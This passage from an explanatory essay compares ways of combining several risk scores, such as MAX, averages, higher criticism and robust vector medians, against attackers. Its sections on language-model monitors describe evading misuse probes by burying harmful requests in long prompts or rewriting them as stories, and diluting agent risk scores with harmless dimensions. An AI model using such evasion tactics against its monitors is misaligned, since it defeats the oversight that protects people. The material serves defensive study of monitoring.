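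A repository that worries about false high scores could require convincing evidence of harm on more than one dimension. Statisticians call this a partial conjunction test. *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing* (2017) uses it to test whether one language-processing algorithm beats another on at least u of n datasets, and credits the general method to Benjamini and Heller (2008). The test uses p-values, where a p-value is the probability that noise alone would give a score at least as high as the one observed. *A covariate-adaptive test for replicability across multiple studies* (2025) gives the claim to disprove as at least n − u + 1 of the n effects being absent. One simple version multiplies the u-th smallest p-value by n − u + 1 and compares the result with α. With u = 1, this is MAX with the Bonferroni correction. If no more than f scores are false, setting u = f + 1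 means at least one of the convincing scores must be honest, but the repository would then miss most harm that shows on f dimensions or fewer.

Corrections of this kind protect against false alarms when the relationship between the scores is unknown, but they don't guarantee that combining the scores leads to better decisions. De Oliveira, Ishii and Lin (2026) prove in *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* that for some decisions, the safest policy is to use the single best source and ignore the rest. Their example is a treatment that is worth 30 to a patient with Covid and −20 to one with flu, when the two diseases are equally likely. A cough occurs in 90% of Covid patients and 50% of flu patients, while a fever occurs in 50% of Covid patients and 90% of flu patients. Nobody has studied how often the two symptoms occur together.

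Treating everyone with a cough gives an average benefit of ½(0.9 × 30 − 0.5 × 20) = 8.5, regardless of how the symptoms are related. Treating everyone without a fever gives 6.5. An OR rule would treat patients who have a cough or no fever. Its benefit falls to 7.5 in the worst case, when the two signs overlap completely among Covid patients and not at all among flu patients. An AND rule, which treats patients with both signs, guarantees only 5. Relying on cough alone is the best policy here if we care only about the worst case.

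This result applies to choices between two actions when the world can be in only two states. A repository faces several kinds of harm that different dimensions detect, so the result doesn't mean that it should trust one dimension and ignore the other six. For more complex decisions, de Oliveira and colleagues find that the safest policy splits the problem into parts and assigns each part to the source that is best at it. The theorem also assumes that the sources are honest. If an attacker controlled the best source, he would control the decision.

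### One large shift or many small ones

For a fair comparison, MAX and averaging should have the same false-alarm rate. If a harmless update gets 100 independent scores that follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, MAX needs a threshold of about 3.3 to limit false alarms to 5% of harmless updates. Averaging the scores is equivalent to summing them, and the sum has a standard deviation of √100 = 10, so its threshold is about 16.5.

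If harm raises a single score, a shift of about 3.3 takes that score over MAX's threshold half the time, while the sum needs a shift of about 16.5 to cross its own threshold as often. If harm instead raises all 100 scores equally, the sum needs a shift of only 0.16 in each, while MAX needs about 0.8. At a shift of 0.16, MAX raises the alarm about 9% of the time, only slightly more often than for a harmless update.

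MAX loses its advantage over the sum when harm shifts about ten of the 100 scores by the same amount. With seven scores and the same 5% false-alarm rate, MAX can detect a smaller shift than the sum when harm affects one or two dimensions, but the sum can detect a smaller shift when harm affects three or more. The repository should therefore prefer MAX if it expects harm on one or two of its seven dimensions, provided the scores have not been tampered with.

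*Global Testing under Sparse Alternatives* (Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan, 2010) studies the same choice for much larger numbers of scores, but compares MAX with analysis of variance (ANOVA), which in the simplest case adds up the squares of the scores. Squaring gives large scores more weight, so ANOVA does better than the plain sum when only one score has shifted. The sum of p squared noise scores varies by about √(2p), and a shift of size A adds about A², so A has to be of the order of p^(1/4) to be detected. MAX needs a shift of about √(2 ln p). For a million scores, these formulas give about 32 for ANOVA and 5.3 for MAX. For a hundred scores, they give 3.2 and 3.0, which are too close to favour either test.

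Arias-Castro and colleagues also show that the best test depends on how many scores have shifted. With p scores, ANOVA is essentially optimal when at least about √p have shifted, and MAX is optimal when no more than about p^(1/4) have. Neither is optimal between those cut-offs. In genetics, one of their motivating examples, researchers may check up to a million places in the genome for the few that affect a trait. For a million scores, the cut-offs are about 1,000 for ANOVA and 32 for MAX, but these are only rough guides because the results describe what happens as p grows without limit.

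A test called higher criticism covers this middle range. The statistician John Tukey introduced the idea with a story about a young psychologist who runs 250 tests and proudly finds 11 significant results at the 5% level. A senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce about 12.5. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher Criticism for Detecting Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures*, turned this into a test that makes the comparison at many significance levels t and takes the largest discrepancy:

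HC = max over t of √n · [(share of p-values below t) − t] / √(t(1 − t)).

In effect, this is an "at least j of n" rule that tries many thresholds and sets a different j for each. Donoho and Jin suggest using it to detect a biological attack early, when a few districts report slightly more illness than usual but none reports enough to raise an alarm by itself.

They prove that higher criticism detects a small group of equal shifts whenever any test could, at least in the limit of very many scores. MAX needs a larger shift when more than about n^(1/4) of the n scores are affected. If harm affects about 250 scores out of a million, their limiting formulas give a smallest detectable shift of about 1.7 standard deviations for higher criticism and 1.9 for MAX. This gap seems fairly small, but it widens as the number of affected scores approaches √n.

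Li and Fithian argue that even this understates how well MAX usually performs, because Donoho and Jin assume all the shifts are the same size. If the sizes vary, a few will be much larger than the rest, and MAX can detect those. Li and Fithian prove that MAX is as good as higher criticism when fewer than about √n scores are shifted, provided that very large shifts are at least as common as under a bell curve and the sizes follow a reasonably regular distribution. In their simulations with 50,000 scores, MAX and higher criticism performed about equally well when harm affected fewer than about 220 scores and the sizes varied in this way. When harm affected about 1,900 or more, the sum of squares did best and MAX did worst.

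MAX with a Bonferroni correction also limits false alarms to the intended rate, however the scores are correlated. Higher criticism can produce far more false alarms than intended when the scores are even slightly correlated.

But an attacker who knows the threshold can undermine the assumption that favours MAX. Rather than let his shifts vary randomly in size, he would do better to keep every score slightly below the threshold, which is much closer to the equal shifts that Donoho and Jin studied. Against this attacker, a repository could use Li and Fithian's hybrid test, which raises the alarm if either MAX or the sum of squares is too high and splits the allowed false alarms equally between the two. In their simulations, it did about as well as higher criticism or better, however many scores had shifted.

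In the example with 100 scores, a hybrid of MAX and the plain sum loses little sensitivity. MAX's threshold rises from 3.3 to 3.5, and the shift that the sum needs in every score rises from 0.16 to 0.20. However, none of these tests can handle false reports. If scores have no upper limit, one false high score can trigger any of them. In the plain sum, one very low false score can also cancel out any number of high ones.

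### Why weights cannot fix an average

The repository might try to prevent dilution by giving the most important dimensions more weight. Lonkar (2026) proves in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* that this can't work in general. The paper concerns software that reads invoices and bank statements, where misreading 1,250.00 as 12,500.00 matters much more than misreading a letter in a paragraph. Lonkar's scores measure quality, but the argument is the same for harm.

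A weighted average can give the higher harm score to the update that is less harmful on a critical dimension. Suppose the weights are positive and add up to 1, and let w be the weight of the critical dimension. Update A scores 1 on that dimension and 0 on everything else, so its average is w. Update B scores b on every dimension, so its average is b. Since w is less than 1, b can be between w and 1, in which case B has the higher average. With seven equal weights, for example, an update that scores 0.15 on everything has a higher average than one that scores 1 on network behaviour and 0 on everything else, which averages about 0.14.

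No set of weights can therefore protect all seven dimensions at the repository's threshold. If every other dimension scores 0, a score of 1 on one dimension brings the weighted average to 0.5 only if that dimension has a weight of at least 0.5, and at most two dimensions can have that much. To protect all seven, the repository would have to lower its threshold to 1/7 or less, and it would then block an update that scored 0.15 on everything.

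Some designers instead use a geometric mean, the n-th root of the product of n scores. It has the same weakness because, as Prost points out, its logarithm is the average of the scores' logarithms. If we turn the password stealer's harm scores into safety scores, it gets 0.1 for network behaviour and 0.9 for everything else. The geometric mean is 0.66, so a repository that required 0.5 for safety would accept the password stealer. The network score would have to be very close to zero to bring the mean below 0.5.

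In Prost's simplest model, each trick an attacker can use raises or lowers each score by a fixed amount and has a fixed cost. A weighted average is safe only if, under its weights, every trick costs the attacker at least as much as it gains him. With any other weights, his gain grows without limit. To choose safe weights, the designer has to know what every trick does. If safe weights exist, taking the lowest score limits the attacker's gain to the gap between his highest and lowest honest scores, even if the designer doesn't know those weights.

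With a weighted average, an attacker also gains from raising any single score, so he can learn to beat the system one score at a time. If the system takes the lowest score instead, an attacker whose scores start out equal gains nothing until he has raised them all. But an attacker with only one low score needs to fake only that one, which is how the password stealer's author gets past MAX. Taking the lowest score also fails if one easy trick raises every score by enough to be worth the effort.

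Prost tested the idea on synthetic data but has not built the system. Taking the lowest score made networks of fake identities, collusion rings and floods of generated papers lose rank once they grew beyond a small size, but it also made the ranking of honest researchers follow quality less closely. The simulations suggest that the theory is coherent, but they don't show how well the system would work against real attackers.

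### Compromises between the two rules

Several rules fall between averaging and MAX. The table shows how some of them perform against the four attacks on seven scores, with 0.5 still the threshold for blocking.

| Rule | Harmful, one honest 0.9 | Broadly harmful, one false 0 | Harmful, only warning falsified to 0 | Harmless, one false 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decision | Block | Block | Block | Pass |
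| Mean | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| Mean of top three | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Mean of top two | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Smooth maximum, τ = 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.09 | 0.37 |
| Smooth maximum, τ = 0.1 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| MAX | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

Every rule passes the harmful update once the attacker has erased its only warning. Any rule that blocks the update with an honest 0.9 also blocks the harmless update with a false 1, since the other six scores are the same. The compromises can differ only in how they handle less extreme cases.

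**The mean of the top few scores** discards the low scores that cause dilution. Averaging the top three defeats the second attack, because a real warning moves up to replace the one the attacker erased. It also ignores a single high score when the others are low, whether that score is false or true. Averaging the top two behaves almost like MAX, and catches the password stealer by the smallest possible margin.

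**A smooth maximum** gives high scores more weight without ignoring the others. *SHARP* (2026), a method for measuring social harm in the output of language models, combines the scores of three judges with the formula

τ · ln[(1/n) Σ e^(xᵢ/τ)].

The result is close to the mean when τ is large and close to the maximum when τ is small. It is never more than τ ln n below the highest score. It also changes smoothly with every score, which helps designers tune a system in small steps. But the three judges score the same response, so their scores are repeated reports. With a small τ, one dishonest judge could raise the combined score almost as easily as under MAX, so a median would be safer.

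*SHARP* then combines four dimensions of harm with a rule modelled on machines that fail if any one part fails. The usual form of such a rule is 1 − Π(1 − xᵢ), where Π means the product of all the factors. Unlike MAX or the mean, it responds both to one high score and to many moderate ones. But small scores add up quickly. An update that scores 0.1 on all seven dimensions gets 0.52, so the repository would block it. *SHARP* uses its combined scores for comparisons and warns against reading them as calibrated probabilities, so blocking updates this way would require a new threshold.

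**An average with hard limits** lets each dimension block an update by itself if its score is bad enough. Lonkar's version accepts a system only if its average quality is at least τ and its error rate on every critical dimension g stays within a limit η_g:

pass only if Q ≥ τ and U_g ≤ η_g for every g.

Here U_g is a cautious upper estimate of the error rate, used because a small test can easily miss rare errors. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a thousand, a tester would need about 2,995 independent examples with no errors. Lonkar offers this as a theoretical framework and reports no trials of it.

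In the repository, a limit of 0.8 on each dimension would block the password stealer, but also the harmless update with a false 1. A hard limit is therefore just as vulnerable as MAX to false scores above the limit. Unlike MAX, it lets the repository set a different limit for each dimension and be stricter where false high scores are difficult to produce. But it also lets attackers aim just below the limit. A score of 0.79 on one dimension and 0.1 on the rest stays under the limit and averages only 0.20.

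*A Non-Intrusive Traffic Analysis Framework for Authorization Risk Detection and Coordinated Response* (2026) reduces the danger from a single false score. It computes a weighted sum of six kinds of risk in web traffic, then raises the total to a fixed minimum if certain dangerous conditions hold. Only a combination of network features can trigger a minimum, such as conflicting claims about a user's identity without a valid login. An attacker therefore has to fake more than one piece of evidence to cause a false alarm, but needs to hide only one to avoid detection.

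The repository could also keep the average and flag cases in which one dimension dominates it. *AURA* (2025), a framework for assessing the risks of AI agents' actions, reports an average and an optional measure of how concentrated the risk is. It lists a low average dominated by one or two scores as a separate category. The password stealer and the harmless update with a false score would both fall into this category. A person could then look for the outside evidence that tells them apart, but this would require a manual review whenever someone falsifies a score.

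## Worst-case scoring in spam filters, model monitors and security ratings

Like whoever wrote the password stealer, spammers need to get something harmful past a filter that also looks at everything around it. Researchers have measured what happens when a spam filter scores a message by its worst part instead of adding up all its parts, and they have now made similar measurements for monitors that watch language models for misuse.

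### Innocent words in spam

A typical statistical spam filter of the early 2000s gave each word a weight and blocked a message if the weights added up to more than a threshold. In a naive Bayes filter, a word's weight is

log [P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate email)],

which is positive for words that are more common in spam and negative for words that are more common in legitimate email. A spammer can leave his advertisement unchanged and paste innocent words below it. Benign scores in an average only dilute the harmful ones, but negative weights in a sum subtract from them, so enough innocent words will cancel out any advertisement.

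Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), counted how many words this takes. They trained two filters on about half a million messages that Hotmail users had labelled, and tested them on 10,000 later ones. One was a naive Bayes filter and the other was a maximum entropy filter, which also adds up word weights but chooses them to separate spam from legitimate email as well as possible. Both had a false-alarm rate of 10%, partly because some users had labelled their email wrongly.

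Adding random dictionary words to spam made it look even more like spam, since many spammers were already padding their messages with such words. Words that were common in news articles or online discussions but rare in spam worked much better. With the best list of these words for each filter, adding 112 words got half of the blocked spam past a naive Bayes filter, and adding 149 did the same for a maximum entropy filter. A spammer who could send test messages to the filter needed only 29 words for naive Bayes and 9 for maximum entropy, though finding them took more than 60,000 tests. With a few thousand tests, the spammer needed 59 and 20.

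The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes when nobody was attacking it, but a spammer who could test messages against it needed to add fewer words to get past it. The filter gave some innocent words very large negative weights, which improved its accuracy on ordinary email but also let a spammer lower a message's spam score substantially by adding a few of those words.

Lowd and Meek found only one effective remedy, which was to retrain the filters frequently. Under their strongest attack, the naive Bayes filter blocked 87% less spam than before and the maximum entropy filter blocked almost none. After retraining on attacked messages, both blocked about as much as they had originally. But the improvement lasts only until spammers find new words, and Lowd and Meek could only hope that filters would adapt faster than spammers.

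### Judging the worst segment

Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge (2008), in *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks*, changed the aggregation rule instead. Their filter splits a message into segments and treats the message as spam if at least one segment is spam. If segment j has probability pⱼ of being spam, the probability for the whole message is

1 − Π(1 − pⱼ).

This is a smooth relative of MAX, so an innocent segment can't lower the total.

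They sorted 36,674 emails from a public collection by date, divided them into 11 batches, and trained each filter on one batch before testing it on the next. In the attack, they added as many as 500 innocent words to half the spam. The table gives the share of spam that each filter caught when 90% of the messages it flagged were spam.

| Filter | No attack | 500 innocent words in half of the spam |
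|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 98.6% | 56.7% |
| Support vector machine | 98.4% | 53.1% |
| Naive Bayes | 98.4% | 50.0% |
| Segments: top and bottom half | 97.2% | 67.3% |
| Segments: words grouped by type | 96.3% | 92.7% |

Since only half of the spam contained extra words, a filter that caught 50% was probably missing nearly all of the attacked messages.

The segment rule helped only if the split separated the innocent words from the advertisement. When Jorgensen and colleagues cut each message in half, a long enough block of padding could fill most of both halves. They strengthened this attack by putting three innocent words before and after every six words of spam, which reduced the share of spam caught to 50.6%. A split based on subtracting the average spam and average legitimate message did no better under attack than logistic regression.

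The best split sorted words into three groups by how common each word was in spam and in legitimate email, regardless of where it appeared in the message. The padding fell mostly into the innocent group and left the spam-like group unchanged. When Jorgensen and colleagues had the filter use only the spam-like group, the attack had no effect, but the filter never caught more than 76% of spam. The innocent words contain real evidence about ordinary messages, even though a spammer can fake them.

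Jorgensen and colleagues also tested a spammer who knew exactly which words the filter used and added all the innocent ones to every spam message. The best segment filter still caught 74% of the spam, compared with less than 6% for each of three ordinary filters, but about 23% of the messages it flagged were legitimate. They considered every filter defeated in practice. All of these attacks tried to get spam past the filter. A saboteur could instead try to get someone's legitimate email flagged by slipping a spam-like paragraph into it. A rule that flags a message for a single bad segment would be especially vulnerable to this.

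### Long prompts and language-model monitors

A modern version of padding is to hide a harmful request in a very long prompt. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind dealt with this when monitoring for people seeking help with cyberattacks. The monitors are probes, small classifiers applied to a language model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. The model computes these anyway, so a probe adds very little computation.

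A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a probe has to combine evidence from all of them. Let xⱼ be the activations for token j, and yⱼ the same activations after a small neural network has transformed them. The letters w, q and v stand for lists of numbers that the probe learns, and h numbers its "heads", which can each look for a different pattern. The main designs are:

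- **Mean:** (1/n) Σⱼ w·xⱼ, the average score over all n tokens.
- **Attention-weighted:** Σₕ [Σⱼ exp(qₕ·yⱼ)(vₕ·yⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(qₕ·yⱼ)], an average in which each head learns which tokens deserve more weight.
- **MultiMax:** Σₕ maxⱼ (vₕ·yⱼ), which takes the highest-scoring token for each head and adds up the heads.
- **Max of rolling means:** maxₜ [Σ αⱼvⱼ / Σ αⱼ], where each sum covers the ten tokens ending at t, vⱼ is a token's score and αⱼ is its attention weight. The probe therefore picks the worst short passage.

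If 100 tokens of a 900,000-token prompt are harmful, they get about 0.01% of the weight in a plain average. Attention can compensate, but each harmful token needs about 9,000 times the weight of an ordinary one for the harmful tokens together to get half of the total. Because the weights are exponentials of the attention scores, each harmful token's score must be higher by ln 9,000 ≈ 9.1, compared with about 4.6 for 100 harmful tokens in a 10,000-token prompt. Training only on short prompts doesn't push a probe to learn such a large gap.

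Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on short prompts and tested them on harmful requests placed before, after or among large amounts of computer code. They measured false alarms on harmless coding requests, padded similarly, that averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The table also includes one probe trained on long prompts, and the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they asked to classify prompts directly.

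| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention-weighted | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| MultiMax | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Max of rolling means | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention-weighted, trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

So averaging failed almost completely on long attacks, and taking a maximum fixed this without any long training examples. Training on long prompts worked too, but cost 22 times as much. (Kramár and colleagues write that attention probes raise too many alarms on long inputs, but in these results the probe raised none and missed most of the attacks.)

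Two other versions of MultiMax, which took the maximum over single tokens, missed no long attacks but flagged 44% and 82% of the long harmless prompts. The theory of MAX predicts something like this. If harmless token scores were independent and followed a bell curve, the highest would typically be about 3.9 standard deviations above average in 10,000 tokens and about 4.8 in 900,000, so a threshold chosen on short prompts would be too low for long ones. Averaging over ten neighbouring tokens probably helps because it makes one stray high score less likely to set off the alarm.

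The best rule depends on how heavily false alarms count against missed attacks. Kramár and colleagues gave false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of missed attacks, because attacks are rare. By that measure, the MultiMax probe in the table had an error of 5.4%, while the attention-weighted probe that missed 88% of long attacks had only 3.5%. The max of rolling means reached 2.6% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 2.0%. Using the probe for clear cases and sending the uncertain 8% to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either alone, though the error bars were wide.

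The long-prompt test dilutes the harmful request but doesn't rewrite it to fool the probe. In a separate test, another Gemini model rewrote each short attack as part of a story, and an automated check confirmed that the story still drew a harmful answer. The max of rolling means missed 42% of these, hardly better than attention (43%) or the mean (48%), while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%. The attacker was still fairly weak, since it rewrote each request once without using the probe's response. Kramár and colleagues say their methods do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, in which the attacker adjusts to the defence.

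A maximum can also be the wrong choice when nobody is attacking. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) introduced the max of rolling means as a probe design for recognising conversations in which a bad answer could cause serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. Across the test datasets, the probes that used every token (attention, a similar weighted average and the plain mean) did best. The two maximum probes came close on one set of medical dialogues, where a few specific words may have been enough to identify the stakes. McKenzie and colleagues think the stakes usually depend on the whole conversation rather than on any single token or short passage.

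### Ratings for computer systems and AI models

Security officials in the US have used a MAX rule for about two decades. Under FIPS 199, a federal standard from 2004, agencies rate the potential harm from a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability as low, moderate or high. If a computer system holds several types of information, its rating for each kind of loss is the highest given to any of those types, known in the standard as the "high water mark". Under FIPS 200, from 2006, the highest of these three ratings becomes the rating for the whole system.

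FIPS 199 includes the example of a power plant's control system. Its sensor readings don't need to be secret, but false or missing readings could be disastrous, so they are rated high for integrity and availability. The routine office data on the same system is rated low for confidentiality, integrity and availability. Under FIPS 200, the whole system counts as high-impact, however much office data it holds.

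The overall high water mark keeps low ratings from diluting a high one, but it can also impose strict secrecy controls on a system with nothing secret. NIST's guidance therefore lets agencies relax controls that serve only a lower-rated goal. CNSSI 1253, which covers national security systems, keeps the three ratings separate instead of using the overall high water mark.

OpenAI once rated its models in a similar way, setting a model's overall risk at its highest rating in any category. The GPT-4o system card (2024) rated the model low for cybersecurity, biological threats and autonomy but medium for persuasion, so its overall risk was medium. Only the model's text crossed the threshold for medium persuasion risk, and only just; its voice was rated low. At the time, OpenAI would not release a model whose overall rating was above medium after safety measures. The company's 2025 framework has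 no overall score. It sets thresholds for each type of dangerous capability and requires safeguards for each threshold a model crosses. A good result in biology still can't make up for a bad one in cybersecurity, but OpenAI can now choose safeguards for the specific danger.

In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) show how much the scoring rule can change a model's rating. They tested 18 language models on 1,188 items from 19 public safety benchmarks. Each item appeared in four altered forms and in a simulated deployment with documents and a conversation history. Readers of the dashboard can average all the results or count only the model's worst result on each item. Switching from the average to the worst result lowered the models' scores by 14 to 37 points out of 100.

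Some of this drop is a real weakness that averaging hides, since a user who gets a refusal can rephrase the request. But noise also lowers the worst of several scores, as it did in Prost's reputation system. A human checker found that only 83% of a sample of altered items still tested the original harm, so some worst scores may come from items whose meaning had changed. The rewording was also not done by an attacker who had studied each model. The dashboard takes the worst score only within each item, then averages across items. The overall score in its published overview is also a plain average, taken over four risk categories. Anthropic's models score 73.5 overall but only 59.8 for harmful manipulation.

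Risk scores for AI agents' actions are often weighted averages, as in *AURA*. In its example, an agent is about to submit someone's personal details to an unfamiliar website. The action scores 0.80 for consent and 0.72 for autonomy, but only 0.58 overall, just below the suggested blocking threshold of 0.60, so the agent asks the user to confirm and then goes ahead. Using the highest score instead of the average would have blocked the action.

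*AURA* also allows a language model to propose new dimensions while the agent is running, which could let an attacker dilute the overall score. Suppose the example's five dimensions have equal weights and an attacker gets the model to add eight harmless ones that each score 0.1. The overall score would then be 0.28, low enough for automatic approval under the sample thresholds. The framework's example is an illustration, and *AURA* reports no test against an attacker.

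Quadri (2026) chooses the scoring rule for each factor separately in *KYA*, a product that Quadri's company, Veldt Labs, makes for monitoring AI agents. An agent that handles public, internal and medical data gets points only for the most sensitive type, because the other two add little to the danger. An agent that can both run code and use a command line gets points for each ability, because having both is worse than having one. This distinction seems sensible, and it depends on what the reports mean rather than on who might falsify them.

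KYA then adds up the factors, multiplies the total by up to 2 for dangerous combinations, and caps it at 100. Since it doesn't divide by the number of factors, harmless ones can't dilute the score. But some evidence, such as a safety audit, subtracts points, so a forged audit could lower the score just as innocent words lower a spam message's score. The caps on each factor also stop most single dangers from deciding the result. For example, the most sensitive data adds 60 points to a base of 5, which makes an agent "high" risk, while "critical" starts at 85.

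Of these rating schemes, only KYA comes with a test against attacks. Quadri reports that it detected 89% of 1,200 hostile inputs from two standard attack tools. That figure comes from the vendor and covers the whole product, including its runtime monitoring, so it is weak evidence for choosing between MAX and SUM. A smaller experiment, which also didn't compare MAX with SUM, scored six agents with and without the multipliers, and two moved to a higher risk level.

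### When one alarming report should not be enough

In nuclear early warning, the worst error is a false alarm, because it could start a war. The United States therefore looks for confirmation from two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles. Satellites detect the heat of a missile's engines, and ground radars then detect the missile in flight. In September 1983, Soviet satellites reported several American missiles after apparently mistaking sunlight on high clouds for rocket exhaust. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, and the ground radars, which sunlight on clouds cannot trigger, showed nothing.

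Requiring both sensors to detect an attack is an AND rule, so an enemy can hide an attack by blinding only one of them. Waiting for the radars also takes several minutes of a missile flight that may last only thirty. The rule would be a poor choice for a package repository, which can block an update for a day while someone checks it.

Worst-case rules can also do harm when engineers use them to train a model. Ordinary training reduces the model's average loss, where loss measures how wrong the model is on an example. This can produce a model that does well on average but badly on a small group of people. Distributionally robust optimisation instead reduces the loss under the worst of a range of plausible changes to the data. One common version minimises the average loss on the fraction α of examples with the highest loss.

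Training examples with false labels tend to have high losses because the model has learned the right answers. Suppose 1% of labels are false and α is 10%, so the worst-case average covers the 10% of examples with the highest losses. The false labels would make up 1% of the examples in ordinary training but could make up 10% of those in the worst-case average. If 10% of labels were false, the model could end up training only on errors.

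Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *DORO*, found that such outliers made worst-case training less accurate and less stable. They drop the share ε of examples with the highest losses and apply the worst-case rule to the rest, much as a trimmed mean drops extreme scores. *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* explains why the two aims conflict. Worst-case training gives difficult examples more weight to guard against changes that happen after the model is trained, whereas robust statistics gives suspicious examples less weight to undo corruption that happened earlier. A rare but correct example can be both difficult and suspicious, so *DORO* may discard a case that the worst-case rule was supposed to protect.

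## Evidence made of many numbers at once

*DORO* evaluates each training example by one number, its loss. But an example changes a model through its gradient, a list, sometimes millions of entries long, of how much and in which direction to change each adjustable number in the model. A text embedding, which represents the meaning of a passage as hundreds or thousands of numbers, and the seven scores that one scanner gives an update are also reports of this kind. Mathematicians call these lists vectors and their entries coordinates. In the repository, each coordinate is a dimension with its own meaning, but a single coordinate of a gradient or an embedding usually means little.

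Medians and trimmed means work on lists of single numbers. Applying them separately to each coordinate of a vector is the obvious extension, but it lets an attacker lie a little in every coordinate at once.

### Small lies that add up

Suppose a very large panel sends reports with 100 coordinates each. The true value of every coordinate is 0, and honest values vary independently around it, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A tenth of the reports are false and have a 1 in every coordinate.

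A false report doesn't look unusual in any one coordinate, since about 16% of honest values are above 1. Its overall distance from the truth, the square root of the sum of the squared coordinates, is 10, which is about the same as for a typical honest report.

The false tenth moves the median of each coordinate by 0.14, as it would for a single score. Over 100 coordinates, the total distance between the medians and the truth is 0.14 × √100 = 1.4. With 10,000 coordinates it is 14, and with a million it is 140. Diakonikolas and Kane give the general rule that the coordinate-wise median can be wrong by an amount proportional to ε√d, where ε is the fraction of false data and d is the number of coordinates. The plain mean does slightly better against this attack, with a total error of 1.0 over 100 coordinates, but larger false values could move it any distance.

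The effect of this error depends on how the medians are used. If the repository applies the MAX rule to them or averages them, the result is off by at most 0.14, however many coordinates there are. But the sum of 100 medians could be off by 14, and any decision based on distances between vectors would be subject to the full √d factor. So a repository that compares each dimension with a threshold can safely use coordinate-wise medians, but a system that compares embeddings or adds up gradients may need a stronger method.

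In federated learning, participants such as phones or hospitals train copies of a model on their own data and send the resulting changes to a server, which averages them. Suppose the honest average is 0.1 in each of 100 coordinates, a vector of length 1, and the server takes the median of each coordinate instead. If a tenth of the participants send values well below 0.1, each median falls by 0.14, from 0.1 to −0.04, and the server changes every coordinate in the wrong direction. An aggregation rule with an error of 0.14 over the whole vector would have kept the direction almost right.

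### Two medians for whole vectors

The geometric median treats each reported vector as a single point. It is the point v with the smallest total distance to all the reports, Σ‖v − xᵢ‖. Every report pulls it with the same force, however distant, so a few extreme false reports have little effect. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), in *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD*, prove that it withstands false reports as long as they are a minority, and note that it can be approximated in time nearly proportional to the amount of data.

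It is still subject to the √d penalty. In the example, the false reports all pull in one direction, while the honest reports surround the truth, so their pulls mostly cancel out. The estimate therefore moves toward the false reports until the honest reports pull it back equally hard. For bell-shaped data, this happens at a distance of roughly ε√d/(1 − ε) from the truth, which is 1.1 with 100 coordinates and 11 with 10,000.

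The Tukey median avoids the penalty by using the positions of the reports along every direction. For any direction v, each report x is reduced to a single number, v·x, which measures how far x lies along v. The median of these numbers is wrong only by an amount proportional to ε. In the example, the false reports lie 10 units out along the diagonal, the direction in which all coordinates increase equally, but they move the median along it by only 0.14. A point that is close to these medians in every direction therefore has a small total error, whatever the number of coordinates.

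There are infinitely many directions to check. Diakonikolas and Kane describe a version that checks only a grid of them, but the size of the grid grows exponentially with d. If it doubled with each coordinate, 100 coordinates would need about 10³⁰ directions. Finding the exact Tukey median is NP-hard in general, so nobody knows a method that stays fast as d grows, and the known faster approximations become less accurate as d increases. Peter Huber complained in 1997 that the robust methods of the time could not handle even a table of about 2,000 rows and 50 columns (cited in Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical*, 2018).

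### The filter algorithm

Diakonikolas, Kane and four colleagues found a way around this in 2016. Their filter does not try to catch every false report, because those that err in random directions mostly cancel out. To move the average far, many false reports have to err in roughly the same direction, which increases the variance in that direction.

If a share ε of the reports moves the average by δ along some direction, those reports must lie about δ/ε from the truth along it. They therefore add at least

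ε × (δ/ε)² = δ²/ε

to the variance. In the example, ε is 0.1 and δ is 1, so the variance along the diagonal should rise by about 10. The filter looks for this kind of excess:

1. Compute the average μ of the reports and their covariance matrix, a d × d table of how each pair of coordinates varies together.
2. Find the direction v in which the reports vary most. This is the top eigenvector of the matrix, and a standard calculation gives it without checking each direction in turn.
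3. If the variance along v is not much larger than honest reports would produce, stop and return the average.
4. Otherwise, give each report the score τᵢ = (v·(xᵢ − μ))², its squared distance from the average along v.
5. Remove reports with high scores or reduce their weight, then return to step 1.

One way to do the last step is to multiply each report's weight by 1 − τᵢ/τ_max, where τ_max is the highest score. In the example, the variance along the diagonal is 9.9 when it should be 1. The average has moved to 1 along the diagonal, so each false report, at 10, scores 81, while the honest reports score about 2 on average. If no honest report scores higher than 81, one round cuts the weight of every false report to zero, and the honest reports together lose between 2% and 3% of their weight.

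A cleverer attacker would spread out his reports, so that the filter removed some honest reports along with the false ones. Diakonikolas and Kane show how to limit this loss. For bell-shaped data, they can choose the cut-off so that fewer than a third of the reports removed in each round are honest. Under weaker assumptions, they remove each report with a probability proportional to its score, which on average removes at least as many false reports as honest ones. They always remove the highest-scoring report, so the process must end. In practice it usually takes only a few rounds, whereas the version that adjusts weights may have to eliminate the false reports one by one.

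The error no longer grows with the number of coordinates. Ignoring constant factors, the bounds are:

- σ√ε if the honest variance is at most σ² in every direction, given about d/ε reports.
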